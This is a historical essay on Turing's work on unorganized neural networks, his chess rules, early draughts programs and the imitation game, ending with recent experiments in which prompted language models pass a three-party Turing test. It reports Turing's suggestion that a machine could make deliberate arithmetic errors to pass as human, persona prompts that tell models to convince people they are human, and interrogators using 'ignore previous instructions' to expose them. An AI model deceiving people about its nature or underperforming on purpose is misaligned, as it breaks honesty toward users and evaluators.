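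Turing found this picture "very satisfactory" from the point of view of genetics, because a random network would need fewer genes than a precise one. Craig Webster, a former member of Copeland and Proudfoot's research project on Turing, makes a similar point in *Unorganized machines and the brain*: human DNA cannot store enough information to specify the position and connections of every neuron. This supports part of Turing's proposal, because experience or chance must then settle many of the details. But a brain could still begin with a good deal of inherited structure, and Turing offered no experiment to show how much.

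Turing thought an unorganized cortex was useless without an education, so he did not expect evolution to have produced many intelligent species, even if such a cortex was easy to produce. A wolf born with a human cortex, he wrote, would gain nothing from it unless it grew up among wolves that could already speak.

Training might turn the infant cortex into something like a universal machine. An adult of this kind would follow very complicated orders but would have no common sense. He would carry out "the most ridiculous orders unflinchingly" and sink into a coma when there were none left. Turing remarked that some people are rather like this, but that most behave quite differently. He called the ability to follow instructions *discipline*, which a universal machine has in the most extreme form. Intelligence also requires *initiative*, which he defined only as whatever must be added to discipline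 to produce intelligence. The task was to discover what initiative consists of in people and to copy it in machines.

The definition is circular, but it let him describe two ways of working. One was to start with the discipline that computers would soon provide and add initiative gradually, with programmers leaving more and more decisions to the machine until its behaviour followed from a few general principles and it needed no further interference. The other was to start with an unorganized machine and try to develop both qualities in it together. Turing wanted people to try both approaches. *The New Machine*, an essay on his logic and the 1948 report, places at the centre of his thinking a dilemma between a perfectly disciplined machine and one with initiative that risks mistakes. Turing treated the two qualities more as parts of one education than as rivals, and pointed out that nobody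 could communicate with a machine that lacked any discipline.

Turing came closest to explaining initiative when he discussed search. Many problems that call for initiative have the form "find a number *n* such that…". Even the problem of writing a program has this form, since one can number all possible programs. Testing the numbers in order would be hopeless, because the number of a useful program would normally lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. Turing suggested that a machine programmed with a system of logic could sometimes do better by going through possible proofs until it found one that solved the problem. He called searches that brains carry out in this way "intellectual search" and expected research on machine intelligence to be largely about them.

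He compared this with two searches that extend beyond a single brain. In "genetical or evolutionary search", nature tries out combinations of genes, with survival as the measure of success. He thought the success of this search gave some support to the idea that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". In "cultural search", the human community as a whole looks for new techniques. Turing wrote that a person on their own develops little intellectual power. People spend about twenty years absorbing the methods of others, and may then add a few discoveries that they pass on.

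Turing's remarks on genetical search take up only a couple of sentences. They concern evolution in nature, and he did not connect them with the B-type. Webster goes further than the report in writing that Turing proposed training his networks with the genetic algorithm, in which a computer breeds candidate solutions and keeps the fittest. The remarks do group evolution with thinking, which was unusual in 1948. The report ends soon afterwards with a small chess experiment.

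### "A bit thin for a year's time off"

Michie remembered Turing being somewhat agitated about handing the report in, and saying that it was "a bit thin for a year's time off!" Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication, according to the minutes of the laboratory's executive committee for 28 September 1948 and the recollections of Turing's friend Robin Gandy. Turing's departure may have influenced this judgement. He had resigned in May to go to Manchester, breaking what Darwin described as a gentleman's agreement to come back for at least two years.

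Darwin's opinion is less strange than it now seems. He had paid for Turing to spend a year on research while the laboratory was failing to build the computer Turing had designed. The resulting report contained an unproved theorem, a training method that Turing himself found disappointing, and speculation about wolves. But Darwin had also asked how much a machine could do for the higher parts of the brain, and the report set out a programme of research on that question. Teuscher and Sanchez, in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, call it the first manifesto of artificial intelligence.

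Despite the laboratory's refusal, Turing could have sent a version to a journal, but he did not. Copeland and Proudfoot blame his "lukewarm interest in publication" for other researchers never hearing of his networks. The report first appeared in 1968, fourteen years after his death, when two members of the laboratory's staff included it in the collection *Cybernetics: Key Papers*. It came out again the following year, with an introduction by Michie, but neither edition attracted much discussion.

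The 1969 edition also contained copying errors. In the passage on training the P-type, Turing had written about replacing the U's, the uncertain entries in the table, but the edition printed zeros instead of U's. This would have puzzled anyone trying to repeat his experiment from that text. Hodges notes that the later *Collected Works* reproduced the 1969 pages with some of the copying errors uncorrected. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) now offers the report for download on its website.

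### How far Turing anticipated connectionism

Connectionism is the study of computing with networks of simple, neuron-like units, which usually learn through changes in the connections between them. Histories of the field usually begin with the American researchers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, then move to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949 and Frank Rosenblatt, who developed a trainable network called the perceptron in the late 1950s. Copeland and Proudfoot argued in 1996 that Turing belongs in this history. They describe him as probably the first person to consider building computing machines from neuron-like elements connected largely at random, and emphasise his idea of training such a network for a task.

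McCulloch and Pitts are the obvious rivals for priority. They too had described networks of two-state neurons, drawing on Turing's 1936 paper. McCulloch later said that they thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine". Turing did not mention them in his report, although he must have heard of their work. The EDVAC report that he read in 1945 referred to it briefly, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a close associate of McCulloch, talked with Turing about cybernetics in the spring of 1947. Gandy remembered Turing calling McCulloch a charlatan after meeting him in about 1949.

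McCulloch and Pitts may have influenced Turing, but they had little to offer on learning. They argued that a fixed network could imitate the effects of learning, such as the growth of new connections, so they did not need to change the network itself. Turing started with a random network and had a teacher alter it until it did what the teacher wanted. Copeland and Proudfoot argue convincingly that he was original in this respect.

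The B-type has a flaw, however, which they were also the first to describe in print. If a unit receives signals *x* and *y* through two connections that both reverse them, it outputs 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is 0 only if *x* and *y* are both 0. The unit therefore computes "*x* or *y*". If one connection is blocked, the unit passes on the other signal, and if both are blocked, it always outputs 0. As Teuscher and Sanchez put it, a B-type unit together with its connections is nothing more than an OR gate.

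Changing an input to a network of OR gates from 0 to 1 can never change its output from 1 to 0, however many gates it contains. No B-type can therefore reverse a signal or compute "one or the other but not both", so Turing's claim that a B-type could do any required job is false. His claim about universality is also false, because a universal machine needs those operations. Any proof he had must have contained an error or applied to a different design.

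The flaw is easy to mend, and three repairs exist.

| Proposed by | Change to the B-type |
|---|---|
| Copeland and Proudfoot | put two switches in each connection, so that the two reversals cancel out |
| Teuscher and Sanchez | add one reversing unit to each switch |
| Webster | leave the switch out of some connections |

Webster explains his version in *The WB-type network, unstable states and evolution* and prefers it because it uses only parts that Turing defined. In *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*, he complains that Copeland and Proudfoot's later article in *Scientific American* presented switches with a "pass unchanged" setting as Turing's own, although they came from the repair. He also points out that they overlooked the switch's alternating condition, or rather believed that it required continual outside interference. Turing's own description shows that Webster is right about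 this. The alternating condition does not fix the B-type, though, because an alternating switch is still either reversing or blocking at every moment.

Repaired networks do work. Webster built one that switches between two logical operations when a training input changes, and he used a genetic algorithm to find another that adds binary digits. Teuscher and Sanchez gave networks of 100 units the harder task of sorting twenty 16-by-16 dot patterns into X's and O's. They used a genetic algorithm on a population of 50 networks, changing the wiring for the first 200 generations while every connection stayed open, and then changing only the switches. This succeeded, but they found that training generally failed if the wiring was badly chosen, and that their method could solve only the simpler problems of this kind in a reasonable time. They scored each network on the same twenty patterns that guided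 its evolution, so the result does not show that it could recognise a new X.

These experiments confirm that Turing's kind of network can learn something, but he had no procedure for deciding which switches to change in order to teach a B-type. The machine he did train, the P-type, had no neurons. He never combined training by reward with random networks, and left that to be done on future electronic computers.

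Copeland and Proudfoot think that B-type networks lacked weighted connections, whose strengths a training procedure can adjust in small steps. Such adjustments let a network approach the right settings gradually, whereas a switch in a B-type makes what they call "a savage all-or-nothing shift". Webster replies that several on-off lines together can carry a graded signal, so that four of them provide five levels. That would make the network's signals smoother, but its teacher would still need a rule for choosing which switch to change.

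In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network, with adjustable weights and a programmed training procedure. They had arrived at much of what Turing planned in 1948 without knowing about his report. Hebb's book and the papers of the British researchers who studied neuron-like machines in the 1950s don't mention Turing's work either. In 1958 Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in London at a symposium hosted by the National Physical Laboratory, for which Turing had written his report ten years earlier. Rosenblatt seems never to have heard of the report.

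## Chess on paper and draughts on the Manchester computer

Turing also designed a chess program. He never ran it on a computer, but people could still play against it because a person can work through such a program by hand.

Turing was already thinking about mechanical chess at Bletchley Park in 1941. Fellow codebreakers told Copeland that he experimented there with two methods that later became standard. One, now called minimax, is to choose the move that leaves the least damage if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. The other is to rank the possible moves by a rule of thumb and examine the most promising first. In the late summer of 1948, Turing and his friend, the economist David Champernowne, devised a set of rules for playing chess that became known as Turochamp. Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against it and lost.

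Champernowne described the rules from memory in 1980 and warned that he might be confusing them with other people's systems. He recalled 10 points for a pawn and 1 point for each square a piece could move to, added into a single total. The only complete version of the rules, in Turing's essay *Chess*, published in 1953, works differently.

### How the rules choose a move

Turing began with a rule for playing perfectly. The machine follows every possible game to its end, marks each final position as a win, draw or loss, and works backwards to find the best move. This is practical for noughts and crosses but hopeless for chess, so the machine has to stop early and estimate who is ahead.

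Turing's chess machine evaluates a position by counting pieces. A pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. The value of a position is White's total divided by Black's (the machine always plays White). Turing preferred the ratio to the difference because it encourages exchanges when White is ahead. If White leads by 20 to 15, the ratio is 1.33. After an exchange of queens the lead is 10 to 5, still five points, but the ratio has risen to 2.

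The machine examines each of its own possible moves and every reply to it. After that, it follows only what Turing called "considerable" moves: recaptures, captures of an undefended piece, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. When none remain, the position is "dead" and the machine counts the pieces. Without this rule, it might stop just after its queen takes a pawn and leave the queen's recapture out of the count. Programmers now call this method quiescence search. Neither side has to make a bad capture, so either may also stop and accept the current count. The machine then works backwards, taking the highest value when White is to move and the lowest when Black is.

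Many moves score equally, especially early in the game. To choose among them, the machine calculates a "position-play value" for the position just after its own move, without looking ahead. Each piece other than a pawn scores the square root of the number of moves it can make, with captures counting double. A rook, bishop or knight earns 1 point if another piece defends it and 1.5 if two do. To account for how exposed the king is, the machine subtracts the square root of the number of moves a queen could make from the king's square. A pawn earns 0.2 for each rank it has advanced and 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends it. Castling, check and the threat of mate earn small bonuses.

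White's first move shows how this works. Chess players letter the columns of the board a to h and number the rows from White's side, so the pawn in front of White's king starts on e2. It can move one square, to e3, or two, to e4. Neither move wins or loses anything, so the choice depends on the position-play value. The table shows how much each move changes this value, with square roots rounded to one decimal place, as Turing rounded them.

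| Contribution | Pawn to e4 | Pawn to e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen, from no moves to 4 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Bishop, from no moves to 5 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Knight, from 2 moves to 3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| King, from no moves to 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Exposure of the king | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Advance of the pawn | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Pawn no longer defended by a piece | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Under Turing's rules, the machine should have moved the pawn one square, but in his record of a game it moved the pawn two. The record lists this move with the correct score of 4.2 and an asterisk to show that every other move scored less.

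Three moves later in the same game, the count of pieces overrode the position-play value. Bishop to d2 had the highest position-play value, 3.6, but it would have blocked the White queen's defence of the pawn on d4. Black could then have taken the pawn without losing anything in return, leaving White with 40 points to Black's 41. The machine instead brought out a knight, a move with a position-play value of only 2.0.

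### The game against Alick Glennie

Turing described the opponent in this game only as "a weak player who did not know the system". The chess journalist Frederic Friedel and the former world champion Garry Kasparov identify him as Alick Glennie, a colleague of Turing's, and place the game in Manchester in 1952. The machine lost in 29 moves.

Two versions of the ending exist. In Turing's typescript, which Copeland prints, Black gives checkmate on move 29. From move 21 onwards, the 1953 book gives different moves. White's queen takes a pawn, and a black rook then attacks the queen, which cannot leave the line because it is shielding the king. White resigns. Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, assume that Turing corrected the typescript before publication.

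In 2004 Mathias Feist, a programmer at the chess software company ChessBase, wrote a working program from the rules. It chooses a move in less than five thousandths of a second, while Turing took a quarter of an hour or more, but it did not reproduce the printed game. Friedel and Kasparov mention ten disagreements, though their annotated score marks eleven, beginning with the first move. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, then wrote his own version from Turing's text, which produced most of the same disagreements. When Friedel asked Donald Michie where the bug might be, Michie told him to "look for it in Alan Turing", who did not care about details.

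This is almost certainly right for the first move. Feist suggests that Turing assumed the shorter pawn move would score the same except for 0.2 less for the pawn, and dismissed it without calculating the king's exposure. In a letter that Copeland quotes, Champernowne also admitted that they had been "a bit slapdash", but he was describing the 1948 trial, not this game.

Some of the other disagreements may have a different cause. Friedel and Kasparov say that the rules prescribe a full search of three single moves. Turing's definition of considerable moves gives only two, White's move and Black's reply, but he also described a dead position as "more than two moves ahead", which could suggest three. The difference matters on the last move of the printed game. In a two-move search, taking the pawn looks safe, because Black's reply captures nothing. A three-move search reveals the loss of the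 queen, and ChessBase's program moves a rook instead. Turing may therefore have followed his rules correctly on that move.

Friedel and Kasparov also credit Turing with unknowingly using alpha–beta pruning, a later technique for skipping moves that cannot affect the outcome. This is too generous, because alpha–beta pruning always chooses the same move as a full search, and Turing's shortcut on the first move gave the wrong one.

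Turing called the program "a caricature of my own play", since he had based it on how he thought when playing. It could not detect forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and he considered it useless in the endgame. He rejected the claim that a program can never play better than its programmer, comparing it to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He thought both claims sound provable but are false. He argued that a fast machine might look one move further ahead than its author could. He expected only a modest advantage from this, as he guessed that a man would need 45 seconds to count the 30 legal moves in a position and a machine 1 second.

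### Two poor players and a paper machine

Turing's 1948 report ends with an experiment for three people. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a paper machine, working out its moves by hand from written rules. C plays against either A or the machine, from a separate room, and tries to tell which. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult", and that this was "a rather idealized form" of an experiment he had actually done. He did not give the result, and two years later he replaced the chess with conversation.

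In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) argue that in this experiment the human approximates the machine. They ask why Turing wanted a poor player as the human contestant. Modern studies suggest that strong players rely more on recognising familiar positions and weak players more on searching through moves, as the machine does. Chess also demands concentration, and elsewhere in the report Turing wrote that a man who concentrates to shut out distractions "approximates a machine".

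This is a weak account of Turing's intentions. The remark about concentration comes from his discussion of outside interference, and he did not connect it with chess. A simpler reason for choosing poor players is that the paper machine played badly, so a strong A would have given himself away by playing well. A strong C might also have spotted the rules behind the machine's moves, and Turing wrote in the same passage that we are little tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict. Temtsin and Bartneck also write as if Turing had reported that C failed to tell the opponents apart, but he wrote only that C might find it difficult. Their more general idea, that such a game could be used to study when people behave like machines, does not depend on what Turing meant.

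### Programs that ran

In February 1951 the Manchester firm Ferranti installed its Mark I, a commercial version of the university's computer, in the laboratory where Turing worked. He began to program Turochamp for it but never finished. Dietrich Prinz, a Ferranti employee who had learned to program the machine at seminars given by Turing and Cicely Popplewell, had a chess program running that November.

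Prinz's program solved only problems in which White must force checkmate in two moves. It used no rules of thumb and tried every possibility until it found a solution. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate-in-two*, its flow diagram had four nested blocks, one for each single move. The program examined several thousand moves on average and was considerably slower than a person. It could not play a whole game because, according to the Computer History Museum's *First Tests*, the computer was not powerful enough. The museum credits Alex Bernstein of IBM with a program that could play one in 1958, though novices could beat it.

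Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow, got further with draughts (checkers). He first wrote a program for the Pilot ACE at the National Physical Laboratory. The Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry *Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), 1950-1951* records that he had it by 23 February 1951, that it filled the machine's memory, and that he tried it on 30 July. It failed because of programming errors, and the engineers altered the computer before he could try again. With Turing's encouragement, he then moved to the Mark I, using Turing's programming handbook.

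The historian David Link has reconstructed the Manchester version from Strachey's papers and describes it in *Resurrection*, the journal of the Computer Conservation Society. Three 32-digit binary numbers represented the board, one for the black pieces, one for the white and one for the kings. The program counted 3 for a king and 1 for an ordinary piece. It could in theory look three moves ahead for each side, but this took so long that it usually looked only three single moves ahead in total.

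At first the program threw its pieces away whenever the opponent was about to get a king. A new king added two points to the opponent's score, while sacrificing a piece lost the program only one. Since captures are compulsory in draughts, each sacrifice also postponed the king until after the search had stopped. To remedy this, Strachey made the program continue searching if either of the last two moves had been a capture, much as Turing had done on paper.

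The program displayed the board on a cathode-ray tube, which Link thinks was probably the first graphical display in any program. It also printed increasingly rude messages to players who made mistakes, ending with the advice to "go and play with a human being". Strachey said in 1952 that it played a complete game at a reasonable speed. Link disagrees, because the code cannot recognise that a game is over. In notes from that summer, quoted in the Bodleian Libraries' *'Draughts. M.U.C. (Manchester University Computer) Programme and Notes etc.', 1952*, Strachey complained that "the strategy is failing badly in the end game". Beside another move, he wrote that it was good and that he had not foreseen it.

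In a well-known story, Strachey arrived at Manchester as an unknown with a very long program, which worked after a few corrections and finished by playing the national anthem on the computer's loudspeaker. In the usual version, this was the draughts program. It may have been a different one, because *God Save the King* (Link, 2016) dates the event to September 1951, while most of the dated draughts papers are from June and July 1952.

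On the evening of 15 May 1951, just after hearing Turing on the radio, Strachey wrote to him and agreed that programming a machine to think would be very like teaching. He divided learning from a teacher into three stages: seeing a few examples of a rule, generalising from them, and testing the result on new cases. He thought the Manchester machine might manage all three until it ran out of storage. His draughts program did none of this, although Arthur Samuel of IBM later added learning to a program based on it.

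### Why chess, and what else

Claude Shannon presented *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* in March 1949 and published it in 1950, three years before Turing's essay appeared. Like Turing, he distinguished perfect play from what a computer could manage. Hsu (2013) explains in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that a perfect evaluation gives every position 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, as Turing's first rule does, while a practical one gives an estimate on a more or less continuous scale.

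Shannon recommended chess because its moves and goal are exactly defined, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, and its separate steps suit a digital computer. He also observed that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a successful program would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow what they mean by the word. Noam Chomsky later took the second course, saying that a computer that beats a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer that wins a weight-lifting competition. IBM's Deep Blue was examining 200 million possible moves a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Copeland concludes that the work leading up to the win taught researchers little or nothing about human thought.

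The programs of the early 1950s were even further from general intelligence. The Mark I was a general-purpose computer and ran both Prinz's chess problems and Strachey's draughts, but neither program could do anything with the other's game. Prinz and Strachey had supplied everything their programs contained about the games. Strachey's surprise at a good move supports a modest part of what Turing had said in 1947, that a program can produce useful results its author did not expect. However, Strachey's program had learned nothing. Turing suggested in 1953 that a chess machine could try out different piece values and keep whichever worked best. He was willing to call that learning, though "not quite representative of learning as we know it".

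Turing had already treated chess as only one option at the end of his 1950 paper. Many people, he wrote, thought it best to start with a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, pointing things out and naming them as one does for a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

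## The imitation game of 1950, its forecast and its results

In 1948 Turing asked whether a chess player could tell a person's moves from a machine's. In 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he extended the test to typed conversation on any subject. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered him reading passages aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy thought Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour.

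### How the game works

Turing first describes the game as played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) answer typed questions from an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows them only as X and Y. At the end the interrogator says which of them is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, a short women's style of the time, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can do the same.

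Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. Eight pages later he restated the question for a single digital computer, this time with a man as B. In this version the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being, while the machine pretends to be human and the man tries to expose it.

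Turing's sample questions show how broad he expected the conversation to be. When asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the contestant replies that it never could write poetry. The contestant takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate with a rook. It takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on this mistake, but later in the paper he explained that a machine could make errors on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal it.

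Turing proposed the imitation game because he saw no good way to settle the question "Can machines think?" directly. Answering it by studying how people normally use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. The game replaced the argument over words with something people could observe. Because the players only type, a machine needs no artificial skin or human voice, yet the interrogator can still ask about almost any field of human activity.

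Turing also had to decide which machines could play. He considered allowing every engineering technique, but a team might then grow a man from a single skin cell and enter him as a machine, so he admitted only digital computers. He kept the original question in view because, he wrote, people would disagree about whether the new one was a fair substitute, and he spent nearly half the paper answering their objections.

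### What the game was meant to establish

The philosopher Ned Block, the cognitive scientist Robert French and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges have all described the game as defining thinking or intelligence by observable behaviour. If they are right, a machine thinks if and only if it plays the game well.

Copeland finds no evidence for this in what Turing wrote. Turing called the game a "criterion", and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that he did not want to give a definition of thinking. In the 1950 paper he pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise fail the test because what it did, though it deserved to be called thinking, was very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that nobody need worry about it if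 a machine did pass.

That answer makes sense only if failing the game doesn't prove that a machine can't think. Copeland therefore treats success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He compares it to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although someone on a ventilator may be alive too. This reading fits Turing's text much better than treating the game as a definition of thinking.

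If the machine simply takes over the man's part in the opening version of the game, its task is to pass as a woman. Susan Sterrett argued in 2000 that this is one of two different tests in the paper. Copeland disputes that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman, citing the later passage in which a man plays B. In 1951 Turing spoke of a machine that could "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said that the machine had to "pretend to be a man". Copeland thinks Turing included the game between the man and the woman to provide a standard for scoring the machine. If interrogators go wrong in four games out of ten when a man imitates a woman, a machine has to mislead them about as often when it imitates a human being. This explains why Turing compared the two error rates, although he never spelled out the scoring.

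Bernardo Gonçalves, a Turing specialist at the University of São Paulo, doubts that Turing was proposing a practical test. He considers it a thought experiment, as the title of his paper *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) indicates. He compares it to Galileo's experiment with falling bodies, which he also regards as a thought experiment. In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he observes that Turing kept changing the conditions, making player B a woman, a man or another machine, and never specified a controlled experiment. Turing then turned from the game to research on learning machines.

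Turing considered a real trial. He wrote that it would be easy to use several interrogators and compile statistics, but that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not those available at the time. This supports Gonçalves as far as 1950 is concerned. But Turing also predicted how often interrogators would be right, and only a real trial could check that. Gonçalves himself quotes the physicist Ernst Mach's remark that thought experiments often prepare the way for physical ones.

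### The machine that looks up its answers

In 1956 Claude Shannon and the American computer scientist John McCarthy described a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. A conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways, so programmers could, in principle, list every possible conversation and write a suitable reply at each point. The machine would find the conversation so far in this list, or "dictionary", and type the reply next to it. No interrogator could distinguish it from a person, although it would only search a table. Block published a version of the argument in 1981, and philosophers usually credit it to him.

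The table would need 10^30 entries even if an interrogator asked ten questions and had only a thousand sensible choices for each, and real interrogators have far more choices.

Copeland replies that such a table would let a machine play the game well without thinking, but only in an imaginary world where someone could store the table and search it in a reasonable time. That possibility would refute a definition, which has to hold in every conceivable case, as "unmarried man" does for "bachelor". A criterion for use in the actual world, however, has to be reliable only there. Shannon and McCarthy did describe Turing's proposal as a definition. Copeland also points to the 1952 discussion, in which Max Newman complained that a full analysis of chess would take a machine thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that this "time factor" was where all the real technical difficulty lay.

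Copeland's reply saves the test but limits what it can show. If the table does not think, then thinking depends partly on how a machine produces its answers, and a good conversation is only evidence that it produces them in the right way. Turing probably would not have objected. In 1950 he accepted that a machine that merely switched on a recording of someone reading a sonnet would be an "easy contrivance", but he thought that a machine that kept giving satisfactory answers under questioning would not be.

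### What Turing forecast

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. The machine would then win at least three games in ten, compared with five in ten against an interrogator who merely guessed. He expected these computers to store about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which is about six thousand times what the Manchester computer could store.

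These numbers belong only to Turing's forecast, though many people have taken them for the test's pass mark. When he set up the test, he compared the interrogator's errors with those in the game between a man and a woman, and he gave no time limit.

In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

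Turing's later forecasts for the game do not quite agree with the first. In his radio talk of May 1951 he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was replying. This implies a higher success rate than the three wins in ten of the first forecast. The 1952 discussion used a different format, in which a jury questions one contestant at a time and decides whether it is a man or a machine. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years", which puts the date at 2052 or later.

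The 1950 and 1952 forecasts are compatible, because misleading an average person for five minutes is much easier than withstanding unlimited questioning. The 1951 forecast is harder to reconcile with the 1952 one, and Turing did not say whether he had changed his mind.

### Contests before the language models

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA followed simple rules to turn a user's own words into replies. In 1966 he described people's conversations with it as a "striking form of Turing's test", though he did not think it understood anything. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), also by Gonçalves, traces the later fashion for practical tests partly to that description.

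The fifty-year period in Turing's forecast ended in 2000. In 1999 the American computer scientist Jim Gray judged in his Turing Award lecture that computers were still some distance from passing the test. Turing had been right about storage, since personal computers by then had more than 125 megabytes of disk space, but nobody had written a program that could pass.

The most regular attempts took place at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the first winner misled interrogators partly by imitating human typing errors. The best program each year received a bronze medal. The silver medal was for fooling half the judges in a three-player game, and the gold was for a harder test that required a robot body. Nobody won either, although the organisers tried games lasting from 5 to 25 minutes.

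In 2014, the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling about a third of the judges. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. The program also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor answers.

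Large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, did much better. In *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model. When the partner was a model, they recognised it only 60 per cent of the time. But players had only one partner in each game, so they could not compare the machine with a person, and they had two minutes rather than the five in Turing's forecast.

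### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with three players and first released their results in 2025. For the published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), they recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and had up to five minutes before deciding which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which typically contained eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

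Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. A basic prompt told each model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions given to the human players. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a longer "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had settled on this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

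ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators. If they could not tell even ELIZA from a human, they were probably guessing or not paying attention, and fooling them would mean little. This table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

| System and prompt | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 |
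| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17 | 25 |

Random guessing would give each system a score of 50 per cent, and Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if it did not score significantly below that. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed among both the students and the Prolific participants. Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, significantly more often than they chose the real people it played against, and LLaMa in 56 per cent. With the basic prompt, the two models passed only among the Prolific participants. ELIZA scored 23 per cent overall, so the interrogators were not just guessing, but GPT-4o did no better.

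These results more than satisfy Turing's forecast. He had expected interrogators to be right at most 70 per cent of the time, and against GPT-4.5 with its persona they were right 27 per cent of the time. Measured by this experiment, his date was about 25 years too early. But his threshold was low. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it, as the Prolific participants were right about ELIZA in 73 per cent of games.

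Few interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited the contestant's style of language as the reason for their choice. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the contestant to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. A contestant's lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that it was human. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they did not believe an AI would be so rude.

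Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now measures how well a contestant matches people's expectations of humans and machines. This explains how GPT-4.5 could be judged human more often than the real people were. It also means the result could change quickly as people become used to the models.

The persona prompt remains the main weakness. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail trivially by admitting it was an AI. They are right that a prompt does not disqualify a machine, but a person had worked out how to seem human and told the model. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen accepts that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

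### Longer games and harder opponents

Because five minutes split between two conversations gives an interrogator little time, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games fixed at 15 minutes. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. In the shorter games, Prolific participants had chosen LLaMa 65 per cent of the time and ELIZA 27 per cent, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little against both. GPT-5 had played no five-minute games, so no such comparison is possible for it. Even with 15 minutes, interrogators did no better than chance against LLaMa or GPT-5.

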